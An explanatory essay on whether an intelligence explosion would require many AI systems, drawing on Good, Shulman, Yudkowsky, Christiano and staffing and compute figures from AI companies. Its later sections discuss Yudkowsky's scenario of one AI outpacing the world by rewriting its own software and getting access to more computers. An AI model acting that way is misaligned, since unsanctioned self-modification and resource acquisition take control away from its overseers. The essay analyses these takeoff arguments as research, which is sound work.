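# Whether an Intelligence Explosion Needs a Large Population of AI Systems

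## What would it mean for AI systems to trigger an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing AI research. Better systems do better research, which produces better systems, and under some assumptions each round takes less time than the last. Nobody knows whether this will happen, and those who think it is possible disagree about how much AI labour it would take. Only some thousands of people do research at the leading AI companies today, so a fairly modest number of capable AI systems could perhaps match them. An intelligence explosion could also require millions of systems, far more computing power, or an economy full of AI systems, and maybe no number of systems would be enough.

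### From one machine to many copies

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Some writers date the paper to 1964 because Good finished the text in May of that year, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*.

I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Those could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and declined to guess what principles they would use.

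Good's argument requires only one such machine. But his definition compares the machine with any single person, and large teams do AI research. A machine that outperforms every individual researcher may still get less done in a month than several thousand of them working in parallel. Good's premises also don't specify how long the machine takes to produce a design or what it needs to test one.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes a different step. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In the paper's models, machines can keep improving machines without an explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the process has to wait for an input that AI cannot supply.

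Recent versions of the argument start from the research workforce. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce then produces better systems. A model about as good as an expert would be enough, even if it didn't outclass every human, provided that a company could run enough copies of it. The loop can also begin earlier, with systems that automate only part of the research.

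How much of AI research AI systems can take over depends on the tasks involved. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre, and divides the work between the two main roles at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. At the time of the workshop, AI systems were most useful for engineering. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models could match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still lagged well behind people in choosing what to aim for.

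The workshop's participants disagreed about where this leads. Those with strong views mostly fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to a high degree of automation and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much earlier. Some observers consider AI tools in research about as momentous as the switch from paper to spreadsheets. Toner and colleagues add that the camps hold different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data on automation may not settle their disagreement. Participants still broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible.

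### What the copies run on

A trained model is a very large set of numbers. Training sets those numbers, which can take three months or more for the most advanced models. A company can then load them onto as many machines as it can spare, and every copy starts work with everything the model learned. Human researchers can't be copied, and each one takes decades to train. But the copies share all of the original's blind spots, so a thousand of them would probably approach a problem in fewer ways than a thousand people.

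Cunningham and colleagues treat three uses of computing power, or compute, as separate inputs to this work. Training compute produces the model. Inference compute runs the finished model, so it limits how many copies can work at once. Experiment compute runs the trials in which human or AI researchers test whether an idea works. A company can move many of its chips from one use to another, so running an extra AI researcher may leave less compute for experiments.

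Chan and colleagues focus on what they call a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays roughly fixed and the gains come from better algorithms, data and code. They focus on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Software gains of this kind can enlarge or improve an AI workforce without new hardware. The same chips can run more copies if models need less computation to run, and they can produce a more capable model, whose copies each do better work, if training becomes more efficient.

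### Two meanings of "explosion"

Researchers use "intelligence explosion" to mean two different things. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

In the stricter sense, an intelligence explosion means that AI capability grows without limit in a finite time, as it does in some equations. Suppose capability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The total time never exceeds 24 months, however many doublings there are. No real process can do this. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast, so the acceleration can't continue forever. The practical effect depends on when it stops. The fifth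 doubling in this example takes about three weeks, compared with a year for the first, and a process that stalled at that point would be an intelligence explosion in the looser sense but not the stricter one. The looser sense is more useful for asking how many AI researchers an explosion would take, because growth can be worrying or welcome without being infinite.

An intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely because "years of advances" presupposes a measure of AI progress, and there are several. One is the cost of training a model of a given ability, and another is what the best model can do, regardless of cost. Cunningham and colleagues note that progress on the first could accelerate without progress on the second doing so. Chan and colleagues concede that they have no precise test for when an explosion has begun.

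A third term, self-sustaining acceleration, avoids some of this trouble. It means AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human staff or chips. The acceleration can be gradual. Growth of 50 per cent in one year, 55 in the next and 60 in the year after would qualify if staff and chips stayed the same. It can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development more than others, producing growth spurts that end when the parts AI cannot improve hold back the rest.

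They chose the term partly to avoid "recursive self-improvement", which people use in incompatible ways. Two of the economists explain in a research note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that some people apply the phrase to any feedback from AI into AI development, while others reserve it for growth that needs no humans at all. Anthropic uses it in a strict sense, to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote in mid-2026 that this had not yet happened.

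### Three thresholds

Three meanings of "enough" are often confused in arguments about how much AI labour is needed: enough to match the work of the human research staff, enough to speed up progress noticeably, and enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

Matching the staff can mean several things. An essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence distinguishes them by what would happen if all the humans left. At "adequacy", research would slow catastrophically but not stop. At "parity", losing the humans would do less damage than losing the AI systems. At "supremacy", research would go faster without the humans.

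The essay uses a comparison with farming to show why the first of these is hard to achieve. Crop yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without tractors and other machines, yet the machines would produce nothing without farmers. Similarly, AI systems could account for most of a company's research output and still be unable to continue the work alone. According to the essay, they were close to adequacy in AI research, though probably short of it.

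A company that replaced 1,000 researchers with AI systems doing the same amount of work would progress at the same pace, perhaps at lower cost. If it kept the human researchers too, it would have twice the labour, but it would probably progress less than twice as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for the same experiment compute.

AI can also produce a noticeable speed-up well before it matches the staff. One machine-learning researcher at the July 2025 workshop said that AI models took 30 minutes to do well-chosen tasks that would have taken hours by hand. Such savings can speed up a project even if the model could never have run it alone. The size of the speed-up depends on how much of the project consists of such tasks.

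Self-sustaining acceleration is a different sort of threshold, because it depends on how the pace of research responds to improvements in software, and only indirectly on the amount of labour. Suppose that better software doubles the effective workforce, and that twice the workforce does twice the research in a given time. If the next software improvement of the same size needs three times as much research as the last one, it will take longer to arrive, and progress will slow. If it needs only one and a half times as much, it will arrive sooner, and progress will accelerate. In this simple model, a very large AI workforce could fall short of the threshold, while a smaller one could pass it in a field where ideas were easier to find. The size of the AI workforce still matters, because doubling a small one adds little to the total when humans do most of the research.

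A company can pass the second threshold without reaching the third. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that AI was already speeding up its work. In a rough calculation dated September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops were still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though they were apparently getting stronger.

The thresholds also bear on the definition of an explosion. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion, but their wording seems to allow another case. If a company went quickly from thousands of human researchers to the equivalent of millions, it might make several years' worth of advances in a few months and then slow down as ideas ran out. Progress would have sped up sharply without the acceleration sustaining itself. People living through this might not care about the distinction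 until the slowdown came. But it matters a good deal for whether an explosion needs many AI systems, because the size of the workforce affects this kind of burst much more directly than it affects whether acceleration can sustain itself.

### Counting AI researchers

The number of copies alone is a poor measure of whether AI systems have reached any of these thresholds. One copy may run for a minute and another for a month, and a copy that works much faster than a person may also make many more mistakes. A better unit is the researcher-equivalent, which is the amount of AI work that adds as much to research as one full-time human researcher.

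If a company runs 300 copies of a model around the clock, they put in 900 agent-workdays every day. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one AI agent, the length of a human workday, whatever the value of its output. If each copy works at twice human speed, but only a quarter of its output is as useful as a human researcher's work and the rest is worthless, the company has 900 × 2 × ¼ = 450 researcher-equivalents. With the same 300 copies, it would have 90 if the useful share were a twentieth, or 2,250 if the share were a quarter but the copies worked at ten times human speed.

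Even this calculation assumes that enough mediocre work adds up to good work, but Chan and colleagues suggest that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. The number of people one AI copy can replace also depends on the task. Going by Anthropic's account of its own models, a copy of Claude might replace more than one person at running an experiment that somebody has already specified, but much less than one at deciding which experiment is worth running. A figure in researcher-equivalents therefore means little unless it also describes the research.

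Chan and colleagues base their own estimate on tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) rather than on a count of copies. They divide the number of tokens that a company's chips can generate in a day by the number that a model generates on a task that would take a human researcher one workday. This accounts for speed and working hours. For quality, they assume that AI systems will reach expert level while costing about as much to run as today's systems do.

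## How many people do frontier AI research today, and what else does the research use?

An estimate in researcher-equivalents needs a human workforce to compare it with. Chan and colleagues write that the frontier companies, which train the most capable models, employ thousands of researchers. It is hard to be much more exact because companies sometimes disclose their total staff but rarely say how many do research, and the number can change by a factor of a hundred or more depending on who counts as a researcher.

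### Staff at the leading companies

The firmest figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), a news report on the filing. Its workforce therefore grew about 2.7-fold a year.

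OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 later that year, according to The Information, a technology news site. By March 2026 it had about 4,500 and planned to reach roughly 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026). Its staff has slightly more than doubled each year on average. The 8,000 figure is a target that two unnamed people described to the newspaper, so it is a poor baseline.

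Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, is older and has grown more slowly. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, puts its staff at about 6,700, growing 1.4 times a year. OpenAI and Anthropic were still well behind it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on the staff, money and computing power behind AI.)

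The LessWrong post gives no growth trend for Meta's AI group or for DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, because there was too little data. It reports only that, by the latest estimates, each had a smaller staff than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A developer that came close to the frontier with a much smaller staff would be good evidence that headcount isn't the main constraint, but nobody can check for this without knowing the headcount.

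Outside estimates can also be badly wrong. *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, estimates that Anthropic had 1,341 employees at the end of 2024, 43 per cent more than the filing's figure. Its estimate for the third quarter of 2023 is 617, about twice the 300 that The Information reported that year. Its mid-2026 estimate of 4,747 fits well with the filing's 5,300 three months later. Because the early estimates are too high, they make Anthropic's growth look slower than it was.

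None of these growth rates can last long. The LessWrong post extends them, "recklessly" by its own description, to project about 26,000 OpenAI employees in July 2027 and 210,000 in July 2030. Growth at one company is also weak evidence of growth in the number of people doing AI research, since a company can double its research staff by hiring from its rivals.

Much of the new hiring isn't for research. Epoch AI analysed job advertisements and found that sales and related work rose from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's open roles within about a year, and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. Many of these jobs are technical, but they involve helping customers to use AI. Futurism may be right to suggest that OpenAI's hiring plan, if confirmed, could undercut the idea that AI companies no longer depend on human staff, but hiring thousands of people to sell and install products doesn't show that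 a company needs more researchers.

### Who counts as a researcher

Technical teams fell from 61 to 56 per cent of Anthropic's employees, according to IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's study of its own workforce. Anthropic attributed the fall to the growth of its business departments and to coding tools that let non-technical employees build software themselves. At 56 per cent, Anthropic's 5,300 employees include about 3,000 technical staff. If the share was 61 per cent when the company had 940 employees, it had about 570 technical staff then, and that number grew roughly fivefold in 21 months.

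Even 3,000 is probably too high an estimate of Anthropic's research staff. Its technical teams presumably include people who build products, keep servers running and protect systems from attack, and only some of that work supports research.

Since early 2025, the junior share of Anthropic's technical staff has fallen from 21 to 14 per cent, and the junior share of new technical hires from 27 to 9 per cent. Technical employees in late 2026 are therefore more experienced on average than those in early 2025, which a headcount doesn't show. A headcount also excludes the software agents working alongside the staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the hours worked by interactive AI agents outnumbered those of employees by six to one.

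Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated the size of the whole field in a 2023 podcast interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He put DeepMind at about 1,000 people based on its public filings, OpenAI at a few hundred, and Anthropic at fewer. Adding Facebook's AI researchers, Google Brain (then a separate Google laboratory) and other groups brought his total to thousands or tens of thousands. He was speaking from memory and gave no breakdown, so the estimate probably can't be much more precise than that tenfold range. It is still useful as a record of 2023, but in 2026 Anthropic alone has more employees than DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together had then.

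Shulman's total left out the people who make AI chips, whom he counted separately: low tens of thousands at the chip designer Nvidia and more than 70,000 at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. They don't belong in the baseline for a software-driven intelligence explosion, but if AI systems also sped up hardware, the human workforce to compare them with would be many times larger.

He also wanted to separate people who develop new methods from people who apply existing ones. Inventing the transformer, the design behind most current language models, counts as developing a new method under his test, but cleaning up a dataset for one business probably doesn't. The line is hard to draw in practice because a new method usually needs engineers to make it work at scale, and they may never be credited as its inventors.

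Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the research organisation Forethought, gives the narrowest count. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, published around the time of GPT-5's launch in 2025, he says there might be only "double digits" of top human researchers driving the biggest innovations, which would mean between ten and 99 people across the field. The article compares replacing them with millions of AI researchers to expanding the AI research workforce from a single family to a city the size of New York.

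Davidson offers this as an impression, and the article gives no names or method for checking it. What companies will pay is some evidence for it. Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to attract key researchers, which would make little sense if it could get the same work from a hundred ordinary hires. But a researcher need not be a genius to be worth that much, because a good idea can affect so much computing power. A researcher whose ideas made $10 billion of compute 1 per cent more productive would be worth $100 million to the company, and a rival with a tenth of the compute would value the same person at a tenth as much.

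Chan and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were ten times fewer human researchers, or if they worked ten times more slowly. That seems right if a random nine-tenths of researchers left, but it is much less obvious if the top few dozen stayed and kept enough engineers. Nobody has tested this, so the value of the thousands of researchers outside Davidson's group remains a matter of judgement. Their value matters a lot for the size of an AI workforce, because it determines whether AI systems would have to replace a few dozen exceptional researchers or several thousand good ones.

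### Where the money and computing power go

Research also uses a great deal of computing power, and the best figures again come from Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, almost three times the $3.152 billion it spent on personnel, according to EconoTimes's report on the filing.

The ratio for research alone could be higher or lower than three to one, because the personnel figure includes sales, legal and finance staff, and the compute figure includes the chips that serve paying customers. Anthropic's revenue in those six months was 14 times that of a year earlier, so a large part of its compute must have gone to serving customers.

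In 2023 Shulman said that salaries at a place like DeepMind had once cost more than the compute for experiments, but that compute spending had more recently grown enormously relative to salaries. OpenAI was on course to spend more than $15 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, by November 2026 Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

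Future commitments are larger still. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that Anthropic had committed to $637 billion of computing, or about $120 million per employee. The contracts run for years and require minimum payments even if the company doesn't use the capacity. This gives the company a strong reason to use all its chips, and it can run research on any that customers don't need.

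How companies use their research compute is less well documented. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. It found a similar pattern at Chinese companies and for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3, whose training data and code are public. The often-quoted cost of a released model's training run is therefore only a small part of the cost of developing it.

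Besides experiments, that 90 per cent can include making training data, large runs that never lead to a release, and running the AI systems that help with research. If final runs take the other 10 per cent, a technique that halves the compute they need frees only 5 per cent of research compute, unless it also reduces the compute that experiments need.

No published figure shows how much inference compute goes to research. Cunningham and colleagues list how research spending is divided among people, data, experiment compute and inference as one of the three biggest unknowns in their subject, along with how fast algorithms improve inside the companies and how much AI systems contribute to the research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report it. Even a finer breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 figures would help little, because AI agents did much less of the work then.

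Companies would also have to agree on what to count. In one common form of training, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from those that succeed. Making the attempts requires running the model, so an accountant could reasonably file the cost under inference, training or data. Two companies that did the same research could therefore report quite different splits.

### Which input is scarce?

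A company can have a small research staff and a large compute bill whether or not computing power is what holds its research back. Imagine one with 1,000 researchers and $3 billion of compute. Its researchers might have more good ideas than they can test and spend their days waiting for chips, in which case hiring more researchers would do little good. But with the same staff and the same bill, the company might instead be using its chips for experiments of doubtful value because nobody has thought of better ones. More researchers would then help a lot.

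With some assumptions, economists can use spending figures to estimate how much more research an extra unit of each input would produce. Suppose a company divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on people adds as much research as the last dollar spent on compute. Then an input's share of the budget can be used to estimate the effect of a small increase in that input. People account for 26 per cent of Anthropic's company-wide combined spending on people and compute. If its research budget is divided the same way, 1 per cent more labour would yield about 0.26 per cent more research.

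An AI workforce might bring a hundredfold increase in labour, though, and for that the budget share isn't enough. The result also depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace experiment compute:

- If research needs the two in fixed proportions (σ = 0), a hundred times the labour with the same compute adds nothing.
- If σ = 1, research output rises by a factor of 100 to the power of 0.26, or about 3.3.
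- If labour can fully stand in for compute (σ is infinite), output rises about 27-fold.

All three results are consistent with the same level of spending, so spending figures can't settle the dispute over whether experiment compute caps progress. Settling it requires evidence about σ.

Prices are more informative than totals, and they suggest that people are scarce too. Anthropic's personnel costs rose almost sixfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, much faster than its staff, so the average employee cost roughly twice as much as a year before. Most of the increase was in stock-based pay, which partly reflects the rapid rise in the company's share value. Still, a company with plenty of good applicants would have less reason to pay so much. Wilmers and colleagues also find that human attention has become the bottleneck for the output of Anthropic's agents, and that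 even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

The case for automating research can't rest on saving salaries. If AI systems replaced Anthropic's entire staff at no cost, the $3.152 billion saved would pay for about a third more compute. But at least $1.9 billion of that was stock-based pay, and the company would have to find buyers for those shares before it could spend the money on compute. The cash saving would cover at most 14 per cent more compute. Any large acceleration would have to come from much more, or much better, research labour than people now supply.

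Because so few people do this research, matching the hours they work looks like a modest target. Anthropic's agents already work far more hours than its staff, but the company still needs its employees.

The table gives the main baselines. The counts of people cover different groups at different dates, so they shouldn't be added together.

| Baseline | Figure | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
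| Anthropic, all staff | about 5,300 | September 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic, technical staff | about 3,000 (56% of all staff) | autumn 2026 | calculated from IT之家 and EconoTimes |
| OpenAI, all staff | about 4,500 | March 2026 | Dear Hueman |
| Google DeepMind, all staff | about 6,700 | 2025 | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
| Meta's AI group and DeepSeek, all staff | each smaller than any of the three companies above | 2025 | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
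| Researchers at frontier companies | thousands | 2026 | Chan and colleagues |
| People working on AI research, whole field | thousands to tens of thousands | 2023 | Shulman, in Patel |
| Top researchers behind the biggest innovations | "double digits" | 2025 | Davidson, in Transformer |
| Anthropic, personnel costs | $3.152 billion | first half of 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure, including customer use | $8.945 billion | first half of 2026 | EconoTimes |
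| OpenAI, cloud computing bill | over $15 billion (forecast) | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, share of research compute outside final training runs | about 90% | 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Inference compute used for research, any company | no public figure | 2026 | none |

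## Why might a small number of AI researchers be enough?

If only a few thousand people drive AI progress, AI systems that did the work of a few thousand more would make a large difference. The argument from this small human base has four steps:

1. Few people do the research that drives frontier AI.
2. AI systems that contribute as much research as those people do would double the total effort.
3. Twice the effort produces better AI systems sooner, and the better systems contribute more than the earlier ones did.
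4. The larger contribution brings the next improvement sooner still, and the cycle repeats.

Probably fewer than 10,000 people do AI research, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. AI labour equivalent to 10,000 researchers would double the effort in a field of that size. In a field of 10 million people, it would add 0.1 per cent, roughly what Shulman guesses the fax machine added to office work.

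The argument depends most on step 3, because doubling the workforce doesn't cause an explosion by itself. An AI workforce could grow because of its own results, whereas a company has to recruit its human staff. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI workforce would grow fast enough to keep progress from slowing down only if doubling the research effort, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. Starting with few human researchers means that the first doubling takes few AI systems, but it doesn't make later improvements any easier to find.

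### Shulman's version

In his 2023 interview with Patel, Shulman proposed watching for the point at which AI systems contribute about as much to AI research as humans do. He imagined 10,000 people looking for better methods, and asked when AI would have the same effect as doubling their number, with the same mix of skills. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a similar point, the "crossover", in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of one of the book's chapters, the crossover comes when much of the effort to improve an AI comes from the AI itself.

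Shulman's example starts with software improvements that double effective compute (computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it) every eight months. If AI doubles researchers' productivity, the next doubling of effective compute takes four months. The resulting models might raise productivity to three times its original level, and the doubling after that would take less than three months if improvements got no harder to find.

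The example treats doubling researchers' productivity as the same as doubling their number. But doubling a workforce probably less than doubles the pace of its work, so AI labour worth 10,000 people may fall short of what the speed-up Shulman describes would require, though perhaps not by much.

Shulman expects step 3 to hold mainly because of the history of computer chips. Over the period covered by the economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the computing power that a dollar buys rose a million-fold, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. That is about 20 doublings of output for just over four doublings of input. Shulman argues that if the improved chips had been running AI researchers, the supply of research labour would have grown far faster than the need for it, even though people often cite the 18-fold rise as proof that progress gets harder.

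The evidence on software was thinner. Shulman recalled that the number of people working on AI software took several years to double, while effective compute from better algorithms doubled in less than a year, measured mainly on image-recognition tests. But he warned that some of this apparent progress came from having more computers, which let researchers run more experiments and train larger models. A software-driven intelligence explosion would benefit less from added computers.

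Shulman thought AI could double human effort well before it matched people at everything. It might automate only some research tasks but do enormous numbers of them because each one costs so little. The work left to people would limit the speedup. If AI did half of a project's work instantly and people did the other half at the old speed, the project would finish in half the time. It could go faster only if AI took over more of the work or if its cheap labour reduced what people had left to do.

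Shulman concluded that human-level AI is "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion", which must start with something weaker. He noted that factories were making tens of millions of advanced AI chips a year. If each chip ran software as efficient as a human brain and with no major weaknesses, it could work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a person, and would have read far more than anyone could. Shulman estimated that each chip might do the work of 40 or more existing researchers, which would increase the research workforce from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions.

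Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* also describes a scenario in which hundreds of millions of AI systems compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what humans can.) This is consistent with the small-base argument, because those systems are the labour that would be available once AI reached human level, and an explosion could begin with much less.

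### How many copies make one researcher?

The AI systems that start an intelligence explosion might each be poor researchers. Shulman expected companies to run "dumber AIs" thousands of times to match one human worker, and described several ways to get good work out of them. A model can answer the same question many times and take a majority vote. It can search through large numbers of options, as DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo did. It can also write a billion programming problems with automatic tests, which no company would have its staff do, and train on the ones that teach it most.

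Voting helps only if the model is already fairly good at the task. If it answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a majority of 101 answers will be right about 98 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. Copies that tend to make the same mistakes would gain less. Automatic tests are more reliable than voting, but nobody has one for deciding whether a research direction is worth a year's work.

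A small number of researcher-equivalents can mean a very large number of copies. Suppose that 1,000 weak copies, each working an eight-hour day, do as much as one researcher. Matching 10,000 researchers would take 10 million eight-hour shifts a day, or about 3.3 million copies running around the clock. But a "deployment" might last only a minute. If 1,000 one-minute runs did a researcher's daily work, matching 10,000 researchers would take 10 million minutes a day, or about 7,000 copies running around the clock. Shulman didn't say how long his thousands of deployments would last, so his account is compatible with either figure.

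### Could one system be enough?

According to an older argument, a single AI system could outpace the rest of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the most detailed version in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

Yudkowsky's version of the small-base argument counts computation instead of people. Seven billion humans, each with 100 billion neurons and 1,000 times as many connections, firing about 100 times a second, performed roughly 10²⁶ operations per second. Yudkowsky thought an AI would need far fewer to compete with humanity, because most people aren't scientists and most scientists don't work on AI. Those who do must sleep, spend many years in education, and explain their ideas to one another in words. He suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as humanity effectively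 applies to AI research.

His evidence included the chess program Deep Rybka 3.0, which played far better than former world champion Garry Kasparov while using 2.8 billion operations per second, millions of times fewer than a crude estimate for a human brain. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is a poor guide to how much computation research needs. Developments since 2013 also count against the estimate. Anthropic spends billions of dollars on compute and still needs its human researchers.

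Yudkowsky also doubted that large groups of humans are as capable as one would expect from their size. He cited Kasparov's 1999 online chess game against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest individual members, but Kasparov won. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, and accepted that this weakened the evidence a good deal.

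In science, too, Yudkowsky saw little sign that adding researchers speeds things up. He mostly blamed human institutions, which a single AI spreading onto more hardware wouldn't have. He acknowledged that the reason might instead be that discoveries have to build on one another in sequence, which would leave extra researchers with little to do and limit an AI in much the same way.

His core argument is about feedback. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons. On average, each neutron produces k new neutrons. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For AI, the equivalent of k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If it were well above 1 and each round of improvement were short,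 a single system could pull ahead of everyone else by rewriting its own software and getting access to more computers.

Quantity matters in a real reactor, where extra layers of uranium raised k because neutrons had more atoms to hit before they escaped. But Yudkowsky offers the pile only as a simple example of feedback, and in his scenario an unshared algorithmic discovery pushes the leading AI over the threshold. The AI wouldn't have to be anything like Good's ultraintelligent machine. Yudkowsky guessed that it would need to be much better than existing programs that optimise other programs, but could be far less capable than a fast version of the mathematician John von Neumann working on many problems in parallel. It might even be a worse computer scientist than humans if it could make many more small improvements than they could. This is close to Shulman's idea that large quantities of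 cheap work can make up for poor quality.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had already argued about the single-system scenario in late 2008. Hanson expected AI to drive growth across the whole economy, with no single project leaving the others behind. In Yudkowsky's account, the outcome depends heavily on whether improvements spread. If there are few leading projects, they keep their methods secret, and their software is too different to share, even a seven-day lead could become decisive. If AI systems are similar and their developers trade improvements, the other projects can keep up. The first two conditions for a runaway leader look fairly realistic, since a handful of companies lead the field and disclose little about their research. The third looks less realistic, because most current language models share the same basic design.

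Even a single system might need a great deal of computing power. Yudkowsky describes a system that can spread over more and more hardware while still pursuing one coherent set of goals. Such a system could do as much work as a million separate copies and use as many chips. If we count it as one system, we learn who controls the work but very little about how much work is needed.

### Would weaker systems get there first?

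In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputed the idea that one system would suddenly become far more capable than the rest. ("Takeoff" is the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world.) He argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first. AI that is mediocre at improving itself would therefore come before AI that is great at it. People would already be using the mediocre version, and progress would be fast, by the time the better one arrived.

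Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed this argument online. Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops don't work so smoothly, because a k of 0.999 is hugely different from a k of 1.001. The arithmetic supports him, since after 10,000 rounds a reaction with a k of 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold, and one with a k of 0.999 has shrunk by about the same factor. Two AI systems that seemed almost equally good at self-improvement could therefore have very different effects.

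But growth can still be slow just past the threshold. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the team to control it. The doubling was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late, which slowed each round. Yudkowsky notes that without this delay, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. An AI improvement loop would also have long delays if each round needed a newly trained model, but improvements to the software around an existing model could arrive much sooner.

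They also disagreed about whether a slightly worse AI would be only slightly less useful. Yudkowsky pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains are very similar to ours but who have achieved nothing comparable. Christiano replied that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, while AI companies work hard to make every model useful. I think this is a reason AI progress could be smoother than evolution, but it doesn't rule out a similar leap in ability. No number of chimpanzees could have designed a reactor, so if AI made such a leap, the number of AI systems would matter much less.

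Christiano's positive case concerns when AI research overtakes human research. Suppose humans contribute 100 units of research a year and AI contributes 10, with AI's contribution doubling annually. The yearly total rises from 110 to 120, 140, 180 and 260. Its growth rate climbs quickly but without a sudden jump, from 9 per cent at the start to 44 per cent in the fifth year, when AI overtakes the humans. Christiano asked why AI would overtake humans only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, when a doubling time of about a year would be enough.

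His objection works better against the claim of a sudden jump than against the claim about numbers. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a point at which AI makes the whole field progress twice as fast, which is very close to the one Shulman proposed watching for. Christiano thought the pace might double again six months later, and again three months after that. Research would then be running at eight times its original speed, and a year's progress would take about six weeks. That would be an intelligence explosion in the looser sense, and it wouldn't require more AI labour than Shulman's version. As Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* points out, a "slow" takeoff can be fast. Christiano also put the chance of a fast takeoff, rather than a gradual one, at about a third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

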